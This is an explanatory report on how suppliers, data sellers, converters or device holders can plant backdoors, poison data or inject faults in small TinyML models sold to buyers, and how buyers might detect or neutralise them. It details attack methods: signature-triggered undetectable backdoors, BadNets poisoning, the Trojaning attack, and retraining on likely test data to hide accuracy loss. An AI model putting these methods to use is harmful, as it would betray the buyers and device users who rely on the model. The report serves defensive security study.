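# Backdoors, poisoned data and hardware faults in TinyML models bought from third parties

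## How a small model reaches its buyer, and who can alter it

TinyML (tiny machine learning) is machine learning that runs on microcontrollers, the small, cheap computers inside wearables, doorbells, toys and factory sensors. Most of the models are neural networks, which use long lists of numbers called weights to turn a sensor reading into an answer such as "cough" or "no cough". Setting those weights, called training, takes data and skill that many product makers lack, so they buy or license a network that someone else has trained.

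A network bought from a third party can behave in ways the buyer did not ask for. The supplier may have hidden a backdoor in it, so that a secret signal changes its output. Someone may have tampered with the training data, or an attacker may disturb the chip that runs the network, for instance by flipping bits in its memory. Often the buyer cannot inspect the model's internals, and an altered model may still pass a test on ordinary inputs.

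The hardware leaves little room for defences. The survey *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 640 KB of working memory, 2 MB of storage and a 120 MHz clock for the NUCLEO-L4R5ZI, a common development board. A Samsung Galaxy S24 phone has 8 GB of memory, more than ten thousand times as much. Some devices have even less than the NUCLEO board. Arduino lists 256 KB of memory, 1 MB of storage and a 64 MHz clock for its Nano 33 BLE Sense Rev2. STMicroelectronics lists at most 40 KB of memory, 256 KB of storage and a 72 MHz clock for its STM32F303RC, a chip researchers have used to test ways of detecting altered models.

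People accept such limits because the chips are cheap. Saha, Sandha and Srivastava (2022), in *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware*, put the price of a typical chip at 5 to 10 US dollars and note that it can run for months on a coin cell. But a device with 40 KB of memory has little space for a second program to check the first. Research on TinyML security also started late. Huckelberry and colleagues counted around 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software from 2015 to 2023, compared with 9 on security, and many of the security papers were about using TinyML to protect other things.

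### From recordings to a running device

The first people who can alter a model are those who supply its training data. Espressif, a chipmaker whose microcontrollers can listen for a wake word, offers to train custom wake-word models on synthetic speech alone, on synthetic speech plus recordings from about 500 crowdsourced speakers, or on at least 20,000 recordings supplied by the customer. The customer may have bought those recordings from another company. Depending on the option, the people who could add bad examples include a data seller or several hundred crowdsourced speakers.

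The supplier then picks a network design that fits the chip and trains it. At this point the supplier holds the data, the training code and the weights, and nobody further down the supply chain has watched the training.

Training normally uses floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each. Storage is scarce on a microcontroller and integer arithmetic is cheap, so the next step is quantisation, which rounds each weight to a small integer, usually of 8 bits. The usual scheme comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, and TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on small devices, adopted it:

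q = round(r/S) + Z

Here r is the original number and q is the stored integer. S, the scale, is the size of one integer step, and Z, the zero-point, is the integer that stands for exactly 0. To recover a number, the device computes S(q − Z), which is close to r but rarely equal to it. Each array of weights has its own S and Z. *iRNN* (2021), a paper on integer-only recurrent networks, derives S by dividing the range of values by the number of available steps.

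Suppose the weights in one layer run from −1.00 to 1.54. Jacob and colleagues keep 8-bit weights between −127 and 127, which gives 254 steps, so S = 2.54/254 = 0.01 and Z = −27. A weight of 0.237 becomes round(23.7) − 27 = −3, which the device reads back as 0.24. A weight of 0.244 also becomes −3. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, here 0.005, but it affects all the weights at once, and many different float models become the same int8 model.

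Jacob and colleagues found that rounding after training leads to significant accuracy drops in small models, so they simulate the rounding during training. Rounding also makes the int8 model a different function from the float model, so testing one does not fully test the other.

Next, a converter turns the model file into code for a particular chip. Imagimob's *DEEPCRAFT™ Model Converter*, made for Infineon microcontrollers, takes a network in one of three common formats and writes two C files, model.c and model.h. It can also quantise the model, so a supplier may hand over a float model and leave the quantising to somebody else. Under the *DEEPCRAFT™ Model Converter Agreement*, the conversion runs either on the customer's computer or online in Imagimob's environment, depending on the type of model. Online conversion means that another company holds the model for a while and returns the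 code that the product will run. STMicroelectronics' equivalent tool for its own chips, *STM32Cube.AI (X-CUBE-AI v10.0)*, also has an online version.

An engineer then writes the code and the weights into the chip's permanent memory, a step called flashing. On Espressif's chips, the speech models have their own storage partition. Espressif's *Model Selection and Loading* gives one command that writes the program and the models together and another that writes only the program. This separation is convenient for debugging, but it also suggests that someone with write access to the storage could replace the model without changing the program.

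A model can change after it is sold. Imagimob's sales page, *DEEPCRAFT™ Ready Models are production-ready Edge AI models*, advertises over-the-air updates, so whoever runs the update service can replace the model later. Saha and colleagues note that some devices fine-tune their models on new sensor data to keep up with changing conditions. After that, the supplier may no longer have a copy of the weights in use.

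Many of the suppliers in 2026 are chipmakers. In *STM32 AI Model Zoo, the largest collection of AI models for MCUs*, STMicroelectronics advertises more than 140 ready-made models for vision, audio and other sensing, many of them already quantised. It gives them away on the code-sharing site GitHub and also has an account on Hugging Face, a general hub for AI models. Imagimob lets customers test its models for free and then charges a royalty per device, while Espressif charges a one-time fee for a custom wake word. Edge Impulse, which Qualcomm bought in March 2025, runs a platform that covers every step from data collection to deployment, so one company can handle the data, training and conversion.

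### What the buyer receives

With an open file, the buyer gets the weights and can inspect them, retrain the network, quantise it again and run any test. According to Imagimob's *DEEPCRAFT™ Ready Models*, the company now sells its catalogue in this form, with each model supplied as a complete project containing data, preprocessing and the trained network. Retraining might weaken a hidden backdoor, but the published performance figures would no longer apply, so the buyer would have to measure performance again.

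A black-box licence gives the buyer less access to the model. Imagimob's *Testing using static library in custom applications* describes models delivered as a compiled library with a header file. The buyer's program can only call one function to pass in sensor data and another to collect a prediction. A skilled reverse engineer might recover the weights from the library, but an ordinary buyer will not, and the licence may forbid trying. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) describes black-box delivery as typical for licensed TinyML models, because owners want to protect their intellectual property. The practice is not universal, since Imagimob has moved to open projects.

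The buyer of a finished device has the least access to the model. A hotel that orders 500 voice-controlled lamps can speak to them and see whether the light comes on. It has no model file and probably no scores, and it has to run every test through a real microphone.

Suppliers recommend checks for ordinary failures. Imagimob advises running the snore detector overnight, or giving the baby-cry detector to someone with a baby. Texas Instruments' *Deployment* describes adding four generated files to a ready-made example program and confirming that the board gives the same answer as the PC. This can reveal a faulty conversion, but not a backdoor that was already in the model on the PC.

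### An example: a keyword spotter for a hoist

Suppose a company makes a small voice-controlled hoist and buys a keyword spotter for it, a model that picks out a few spoken commands. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021), which presents the first industry-standard benchmark for TinyML, gives figures for a real keyword spotter. That model sorts a sound into 12 classes: ten words, "unknown" and "silence". Its training and test data come from a public collection of 105,829 utterances by 2,618 speakers, and no speaker appears in both sets.

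The network has 38,600 parameters, and the int8 file takes up 52.5 KB. Stored as floating-point numbers, the parameters alone would need about 154 KB, more than half the storage of the STM32F303RC. The int8 model classified 91.6% of the full test set correctly, and 91.7% of a random sample of 1,000 recordings.

The hoist maker receives the int8 file and runs the same kind of test. The model classifies 917 of 1,000 recordings correctly. This share is its *clean accuracy*, the proportion of inputs without a trigger that it classifies correctly. With a sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence), so the buyer could not reliably tell this model from one that was a point worse. The benchmark's pass mark is 90%, so the model could make 17 more mistakes and still pass.

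Now suppose the supplier trained the network to answer "go" whenever a faint tone plays under a word. The tone is the *trigger*. To measure how well the backdoor works, the supplier mixes the tone into 1,000 recordings of other words. If the network labels 950 of them "go", the *attack success rate* is 95%. The buyer cannot run this test without knowing about the tone. Clean accuracy and attack success rate can both be high in the same model, which is what an attacker wants. Imagimob advertises that its cough detector captures at least 94% of coughs and that its siren detector captures over 95% of sirens. Those figures measure performance on ordinary sounds and don't measure how the detectors would respond to a trigger.

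### Backdoors, poisoned data and faults overlap

Paul and Zuzak sort attacks on a model's integrity into three types. Trojan, or backdoor, attacks make the model give a wrong answer when a trigger is present but leave it otherwise normal. Poisoning attacks retrain or fine-tune the model on malicious data to damage its performance on one class or all classes. Fault injection causes hardware errors by physical means, such as temperature changes, voltage changes or electromagnetic pulses. Paul and Zuzak also count attacks that flip individual bits of the stored weights as fault injection.

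These labels are useful but can overlap, because each describes a different aspect of an attack. "Backdoor" refers to a behaviour, "data poisoning" to a route into the model, and "fault injection" to a disturbance of the hardware. Paul and Zuzak note that Trojan attackers typically retrain the model on a malicious dataset, so their first two classes often share a method.

In the hoist example, a data seller could poison the data by adding a few hundred recordings that contain the tone and carry the label "go", which would create a backdoor. The seller could instead relabel some recordings of "stop" as "unknown". That would also be poisoning, but it would make the model miss some commands to stop without creating a backdoor. A test on ordinary recordings could reveal this, but the drop in overall accuracy may be too small to notice. If the 12 classes were equally common, the sample would contain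 about 83 recordings of "stop", and missing an extra one in five of them would mean about 17 fewer correct answers. The model would still score 90% and pass. A buyer who measured accuracy on "stop" separately would be much more likely to notice the problem.

A supplier who has the weights could also build a backdoor by editing them directly, without poisoned data. Someone who can flip bits in the device's memory might plant one after the sale. A voltage disturbance that makes the hoist misread a single command is a fault that involves no backdoor and no lasting change to the model. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change that someone makes to the circuit before the chip goes on sale, and it can make the device misbehave even when the model file is clean.

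### Who can attack, and when

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, when the attacker acts and what the attacker can reach. For a bought model the main cases look like this:

| Attacker | Moment | Access | Possible attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data seller or contributor | Before training | Some of the training examples | Poisoned data, with or without a trigger |
| Supplier | During training | Data, training code and weights | Almost any change to the model |
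| Model hub, converter or integrator | Between training and flashing | Model file or generated code | Edited or substituted model |
| Chip designer or manufacturer | Before the chip is on sale | The circuit | Hardware Trojan |
| Update service, or someone who breaks into it | After the sale | Every device that accepts its updates | Replacement model |
| Person with the device in hand | After deployment | Storage, power supply, sensors | Rewritten weights, injected faults |

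The attacks in these rows differ a lot in scale. A person with a screwdriver and a voltage source can attack only one hoist at a time, while a supplier or an update service can reach every hoist the company has sold, without special equipment.

Research on TinyML has tended to focus on attacks against deployed devices. Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker who has physical or remote access to the device, can send arbitrary packets on its network and has the tools for complex physical attacks. They assume physical access for most of the attacks they survey, including backdoors. But they also call for thorough screening for backdoors before deployment and identify over-the-air updates as a significant concern.

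Paul and Zuzak come closest to the buyer's situation, since they treat backdoors, poisoning and faults together and assume a licensed model whose internals the buyer cannot see. They monitor the chip's power consumption for signs that the model has changed. But they assume an attacker can reach the device only after deployment. The buyer must first record a reference power trace for later comparison, in a trusted environment and with a model "free of integrity violations".

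That assumption is reasonable for a sensor bolted to a fence, where the worry is a passer-by with a laptop, but it may not hold if the supplier is dishonest. If the keyword spotter arrived with the tone backdoor already in it, the reference trace would be a recording of the backdoored model, and every later recording would match. Paul and Zuzak write that their method needs no trust in the model's owner, and they discuss owners who might conceal their own manipulation. But their method only removes the need for the owner's help with the checking. The buyer still has to trust that the owner delivered a clean model. A buyer who doubts that has to look for the backdoor in the delivered model, without a clean copy to compare it with.

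## What theory says about hiding a backdoor from a buyer

A buyer who has no clean copy can still test the delivered model on ordinary inputs. Suppose the hoist maker plays 1,000 recordings of words other than "go", and the model never mistakes any of them for "go". If the true rate of this error were p, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 recordings would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the buyer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of tests.

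The bound holds only for recordings like the ones in the test. Suppose the trigger is a sound that occurs by chance in one clip in 100,000. The probability that it appears at least once in 1,000 clips is 1 − 0.99999^1000, or about 1%. For a 95% chance of including it at least once, the buyer would need about 300,000 clips, which take 83 hours to play at one second each. A model with 91.7% clean accuracy would make about 25,000 ordinary mistakes on those clips, and the buyer would have to tell these apart from the few that the trigger caused.

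The attacker chooses the trigger and can make it much rarer than that.

### A signature as the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could secretly sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the requested amount. Spot checks would miss the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the change.

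A backdoor can be defined as a pair of procedures. The first trains the model and produces a secret key, and the second uses the key to alter an input slightly so that the model changes its answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter n, such as the length of a signature.

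Their simplest backdoor uses a checksum. The supplier divides the numbers in an input into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. For each group, the model checks whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even. If all n results match the secret string, the model outputs the answer encoded in the sign of one chosen number instead of its normal answer. A given input matches by chance with probability 2^−n. An attacker who knows the string can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group.

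But anyone who reads the network can find the string, and a large enough collection of triggered inputs also gives it away. Digital signatures solve this problem. A signature scheme has a private key, which produces a signature for a message, and a public key, which lets anyone check the signature but doesn't help them forge one. The supplier builds the public key into the model and keeps the private key. The backdoored model then treats each input as three parts (w, y, σ) and computes:

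- (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
- h(w, y, σ), otherwise

Here h is the clean model, w is most of the input, y is one bit that sets the attacker's chosen answer, and σ is the part of the input that can hold a signature. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature over σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature.

The clean and backdoored models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so a buyer who found a difference by sending queries would have forged a signature. The construction works for any model whose input is long enough to hold the signature and the extra bit. It also requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them.

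A buyer who can see the weights may recognise the signature check and reject the model, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who records one of these inputs could replay it but couldn't make a new one.

Fine-tuning may not help either. On ordinary inputs the signature check always returns the same negative result, so in most natural versions training should leave its weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to freeze an entire network by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly then has no effect on the output, so gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves every weight unchanged. For the 52.5 KB keyword spotter, the two extra copies would add about 105 KB, and a buyer who tried to fine-tune it would probably notice that nothing had changed.

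### When the buyer can see the weights

The 2022 paper has a stronger result for buyers with full access to the model, but it covers far fewer models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and each bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. A malicious supplier picks a secret key s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s falls very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or 3.5. Adding s to an input then moves the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half turns. Every cosine changes sign, and so does the final answer. (The proof requires that the original sum isn't too close to zero.)

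The altered gᵢ still look random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test that distinguishes them from unaltered ones would also solve certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. If they are hard, practical detectors that search for statistical traces will fail on this kind of network. A similar construction works for a simple one-layer network with another common activation function, under a different hardness assumption.

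The supplier can use the right data and training code and plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A buyer who demands proof that the training ran correctly would therefore also have to supply the random numbers or get proof that they were generated honestly.

Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can easily copy this backdoor by subtracting one from the other to get the key. A more basic objection is that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the model) than the key provides, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the supplier little advantage over a skilled outsider.

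Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectability to deeper networks with a different kind of backdoor. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The supplier picks a secret key z, a list of +1s and −1s, then draws the matrix so that z almost cancels out in every row. Adding z to any input therefore barely changes the output. Someone with the key can produce two different inputs that get nearly the same output, but can't use it to force a chosen answer. Without the key, finding any such pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

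Here even a detector with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of only about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, where the first layer turns n numbers into m. This is a strong guarantee when n is much larger than m. In the paper's demonstration on clothing images, the first layer turns 784 numbers into 256, and √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the guarantee is weak at that size. The paper leaves the exact figure for future work.

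The later layers also have to keep different inputs apart, so they can't narrow the signal. Bogdanov and colleagues used a model that produces image embeddings (lists of numbers that describe an image) because a ten-class classifier would probably have failed this requirement. A keyword spotter with 12 outputs has the same problem.

Two other papers deal with more familiar models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the with-weights approach to pre-trained image classifiers with several layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also works with modern classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence as experimental, in that the backdoor survived several defences. Kalavasis and colleagues earlier covered a broad class of networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs to hide how they work but is still far too inefficient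 for practical use.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a buyer might remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to people washing their hands without checking for germs first.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

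Suppose a model's correct output is close to a linear function of its input, so it changes at a nearly constant rate along any straight line. To label a suspicious input, the buyer picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the results to the suspicious input. The buyer chooses the points so that each looks like an ordinary random input on its own, so a backdoor that few inputs trigger will probably affect neither. The buyer repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates.

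The number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input, but the error does. In the basic version, to get a final answer within δ of the target, the buyer needs a model that is usually accurate to within δ/(20n), where n is the number of inputs. With 500 inputs, that is 10,000 times more precise than the final answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials. They also have a method that rebuilds the whole model when the true labels depend on a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The buyer queries the model to find the patterns, then remeasures their strength on trusted data, so the supplier's choices no longer influence the result.

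All these guarantees require the model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can test, and the true labels to fit the assumed pattern, which the buyer usually has to take on trust. They probably don't cover the hoist. The linear method assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, and speech recordings aren't. A nearly linear rule probably can't separate "stop" from "go" either, since the company would then have little need for a neural network.

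The methods need only queries, so they would work for buyers of licensed models who receive a compiled library. But each decision takes several runs of the model, which uses extra time and battery power on a small device.

Smoothing is a simpler defence. The buyer runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger is much smaller than the noise. But a supplier who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. According to the 2024 paper, a supplier can also corrupt the answers for every input near a chosen target, so that their average is also wrong.

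### Would any of this fit in a small model?

The checksum alone is enough to hide a backdoor from a buyer who can only send queries. With n = 64, the secret string takes 8 bytes, and the check only has to read the signs of the inputs. A buyer who sent 1,000 queries a second for a year would have about a 1 in 600 million chance of triggering the backdoor. These figures come from the construction rather than a test on a device, but a microcontroller could probably run the check.

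A signature would better protect the supplier's secret if someone later reverse-engineered the code. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version built alongside an image classifier and reports heavy computation as its main drawback. On a microcontroller, the amount of computation would depend on how the supplier delivers the model.

In a compiled library, the signature check can be ordinary program code. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, and checking it takes very roughly 4,000 multiplications of 256-bit numbers. A 32-bit chip splits each of those into 64 smaller multiplications, about 256,000 in all. With additions and memory access, the total might be one to three million clock cycles, or 16 to 47 milliseconds at 64 MHz. This is a rough estimate, not a measurement, but a hoist that listens for one command a second would probably have time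 for the check.

If the buyer receives a model file, the supplier has to build the signature check out of network layers. The 2022 paper gives a four-layer design for a lattice-based signature. The first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature. Even with a 256-bit message and a 512-bit signature, which is short for a lattice scheme, that makes 131,072 products. At one byte each, they would fill 128 KB of working memory, over three times what the STM32F303RC has. Each unit in the next layer could need another 128 KB of weights, more than twice the size of the whole keyword spotter. A cleverer design might be smaller, but whether a signature check can fit in a model file of tens of kilobytes is an open question.

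Quantisation can't make it easier to detect a backdoor that stays hidden even when the buyer has the weights. Rounding is quick, so a buyer who could tell backdoored int8 models from clean ones could also tell the float models apart by rounding them first.

Rounding could still stop a backdoor from working. In a small experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, the secret list z cancelled out to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while search methods without the key got no closer than 0.03. The 8-bit example earlier in this report moved weights by up to 0.005, more than ten million times the size of the planted remainder. An int8 version would therefore probably lose most of the supplier's advantage, although this is an inference from the numbers. A supplier could try to design the integer weights directly, but the proof assumes normally distributed ones. (Other backdoors do the opposite and appear only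 after quantisation.)

The signature proof also assumes that the attacker can set the input bits exactly. That is realistic for an online loan application but not for the hoist, whose microphone picks up background noise along with the commands. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a signature can survive some damage, but the longer signature would take up more of the input. An attacker could much more easily play a faint tone as the trigger.

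## Experiments with backdoors trained into small models

A supplier who controls the training can teach a network to respond to a faint tone by adding some extra examples to ordinary training, with no need for cryptography. The first experiments, published in 2017 and 2018, used digits, road signs, faces and speech. Newer ones test networks sized for phones and 8-bit networks on microcontrollers.

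### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a user who sends their own network design to an outside trainer and gets the weights back. The user tests the network on examples the trainer has never seen and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target. A malicious trainer must therefore produce a network that passes this test but gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present.

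Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, write both goals as one sum, which training makes as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(F(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(F(xⱼ ⊕ t), c)

F is the network and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. The first sum covers ordinary examples xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. The second covers examples xⱼ from classes other than the target c, after the attacker has inserted the trigger t, and it penalises every answer except c. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the desired answer. If a recording of "stop" has a tone under it and the keyword spotter gives "go" a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. It falls to 0.01 when the probability reaches 99%.

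The two sums need not conflict. A clip of "stop" and its copy with the tone differ only in the tone, so the network can fit both labels by learning to detect it.

Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to each copy, and gave the copies the attacker's label. They then retrained the network on the originals and the copies together. In some cases they also had to change training settings such as the step size, which a supplier can do but someone who only sells data cannot.

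Their first network read handwritten digits, and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Without the backdoor, the network was 99.5% accurate. The backdoor raised the error on ordinary images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.9% of triggered images got the attacker's label. The attack worked even when triggered images made up 10% of the training set.

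This network was already small enough for a microcontroller. Its layer sizes add up to about 281,000 parameters, so an 8-bit version would take about 281 KB. That fits easily in the NUCLEO board's 2 MB but is slightly too big for the STM32F303RC. Huckelberry and colleagues cite BadNets as evidence that backdoors work on LeNet-5, an early digit-recognition network that TinyML developers still use.

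An attacker who could change the design would add a second network to look for the trigger and a switch to choose between the two networks' outputs. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether one network of fixed design could both classify images and detect the trigger. In the digit reader, they found that some first-layer filters (small grids of weights that scan the image for a pattern) had become trigger detectors.

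They repeated the attack on a much larger network that recognises US road signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, and the network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed limit signs. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

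The averages conceal some larger losses in accuracy. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each class separately would have had reason to suspect the model.

Retraining did not fully remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the US network and retrains its last layers to read Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. The trigger could no longer force a particular answer, since the classes had changed, but it still caused mistakes. An attacker could lower accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1% by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, though this also lowered accuracy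 on clean signs to 68.3%.

### The Trojaning attack

An intermediary often has a finished model but not its training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how to add a backdoor without that data.

The attacker first chooses which part of the input will hold the trigger, such as a short stretch of a recording, and looks for a neuron that this part can strongly affect. An optimisation program then adjusts the trigger until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. In a face recogniser, Liu and colleagues raised one neuron's value from 0 to 107 this way. A neuron they picked at random stayed at 0, and a backdoor built on it worked on 47.4% of the original images with the trigger added, compared with 91.6% for the first neuron.

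Next, the attacker makes substitute training data. For each person the face recogniser could identify, Liu and colleagues started from an average of unrelated public photographs and adjusted it until the network assigned it to that person with near certainty. Most of the pictures didn't look like the person, but they could replace the missing photographs during retraining.

In the last step, the attacker makes a copy of each substitute with the trigger added, labels the copy with the target, and retrains the layers after the chosen neuron. This strengthens the connection from that neuron to the target answer. It also weakens other connections to the target, so that ordinary inputs don't activate the backdoor.

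The attacker can't choose just any trigger. Liu and colleagues tried to use ordinary logos as triggers and failed, because a logo tends to affect many neurons slightly and no single neuron strongly. An intermediary who used this method on the keyword spotter couldn't choose a tone as the trigger and would have to use whatever noise the optimisation produced.

The method did work on speech. When the trigger noise filled 15% of the recording, a speech recogniser's accuracy dropped from about 99% to 97.5%, and every triggered recording produced the target word. When the noise filled only 5%, accuracy fell to 92.0% and the attack succeeded on 82.8% of the original recordings. The whole process took about seven hours on a laptop, most of it spent making the substitute data.

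Liu and colleagues also showed how to hide the loss of accuracy. They retrained the speech recogniser with the data that a buyer might use for testing added to the retraining set, and its score went back up to 99.0%. This trick could fool the hoist maker if it tests with the benchmark's public recordings, because a dishonest supplier can train on the same files. New recordings made by its own staff would be a better test.

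An int8 file is built for running rather than training, so an intermediary has to convert it to a trainable form before adding a backdoor. Wei and colleagues did this with models from Android apps. They searched 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models. To attack one, they rebuild the network layer by layer in a trainable form, copy the weights across and check that both versions give the same outputs. They then retrain it on newly collected data, convert it back to the original format and replace the original model with it. The same steps would probably work on a keyword spotter delivered as a model file, but a compiled library would first need reverse engineering.

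### Does a small network have room for a backdoor?

A hidden task takes up some of a network's capacity. A very small network might therefore fail to learn it, or lose so much accuracy that the buyer rejects the model.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that a model needs a considerably more complex decision rule to learn a backdoor. Some simple models stayed accurate on clean data and didn't learn the backdoor at all. But an attacker could overcome much of this protection by using more poisoned examples or a bigger, more visible trigger.

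*SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers for image classifiers, also found large models more vulnerable. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found the same in tests of networks with up to 30 million parameters. In *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), an attacker with a single picture of the target class succeeded 46.6% of the time against a small network for recognizing digits, and 70% to 92% of the time against larger networks for recognizing road signs, eyes and faces. The tasks also differed, so size may not explain the whole gap.

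Wei and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they put a BadNets backdoor into four networks that all do the same job, sorting photographs into 1,000 classes:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 68.1% | 57.7% | 88.9% |
| NASNet-Mobile | 5.3 million | 71.2% | 59.7% | 95.4% |
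| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 68.1% | 63.8% | 91.3% |
| VGG16 | 138.4 million | 64.3% | 58.5% | 92.1% |

The backdoor worked in all four networks, but the two phone-sized ones lost 10 to 12 points of accuracy and the two large ones lost 4 to 6. Wei and colleagues' own attack hides a different, nearly invisible trigger in each image. It reduced accuracy less, by 7 to 9 points in the small networks and 3 to 4 in the large ones.

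A 10-point loss in accuracy would reveal the supplier's tampering, but sorting photographs into 1,000 classes is hard, and a network of this size has little spare capacity. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), whose test data include a ten-class photo set and a 43-class road-sign set, reports success rates above 98% on MobileNetV2 with high clean accuracy. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a backdoor designed to change a network's energy use. The backdoor reduced accuracy only slightly on the ten-class photo set, but results were worse on a more varied set. The paper suggests that relatively shallow networks struggled to learn both tasks.

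*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for TinyML. The researchers trained small image networks, converted them to 8-bit integers and built them for the same type of chip as the NUCLEO board's. They mainly studied triggers caused by hardware faults, but they also tested an ordinary one-pixel trigger. With that trigger, the digit reader was 99.3% accurate on clean images and the attack success rate was 99.7%. For a network trained on the ten-class photo set, the figures were 80.0% and 95.3%. The paper gives 100 test cases for the success rates, so 99.7% is presumably an average over several runs. These backdoors survived rounding to 8 bits, which lattice-based backdoors probably would not.

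Small size alone doesn't make a network safe from backdoors. A small network is harder to backdoor when its main task already strains its capacity or when the trigger is faint, but adding a simple trigger to a network with a dozen classes may barely affect its performance. *Attack of the Tails* (2020), which studied models trained jointly by many devices, found that thinner networks were harder to backdoor but also worse at their main task, so making a network even smaller as a defence has a drawback.

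The keyword spotter has only 12 classes, and a steady tone is a simple pattern. The model would therefore probably have enough capacity to learn the backdoor with a drop in accuracy too small for the hoist maker's test to reveal.

### Detectors that need the weights

A buyer who receives an open project can look for a backdoor with the method of *Neural Cleanse*, which searches for an unusually small change that makes the model give every input the same label. It normally takes a large change to the sound to make a model classify every "stop", "left" and "yes" as "go", but in the backdoored model a faint tone is enough.

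For each class, the program searches for the smallest change that pushes all the buyer's clean samples into that class. It then compares the sizes of these changes:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how far the sizes typically are from their median. The program flags a class if its change is unusually small and its index is above 2. Suppose the median size for the keyword spotter's 12 classes is 50 and the MAD is 5. If "go" needs a change of only 8, its index is 42/7.4, or about 5.7, and the program flags it. If the supplier had used a trigger of size 38, the index would be 1.6 and "go" would pass.

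The search needs the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each input number. Someone with the weights can calculate them on a PC, though they must first convert an int8 model back into a trainable form. A buyer who has only a compiled library can't use the method directly. The search doesn't need to run on the microcontroller, because the check takes place before the product ships.

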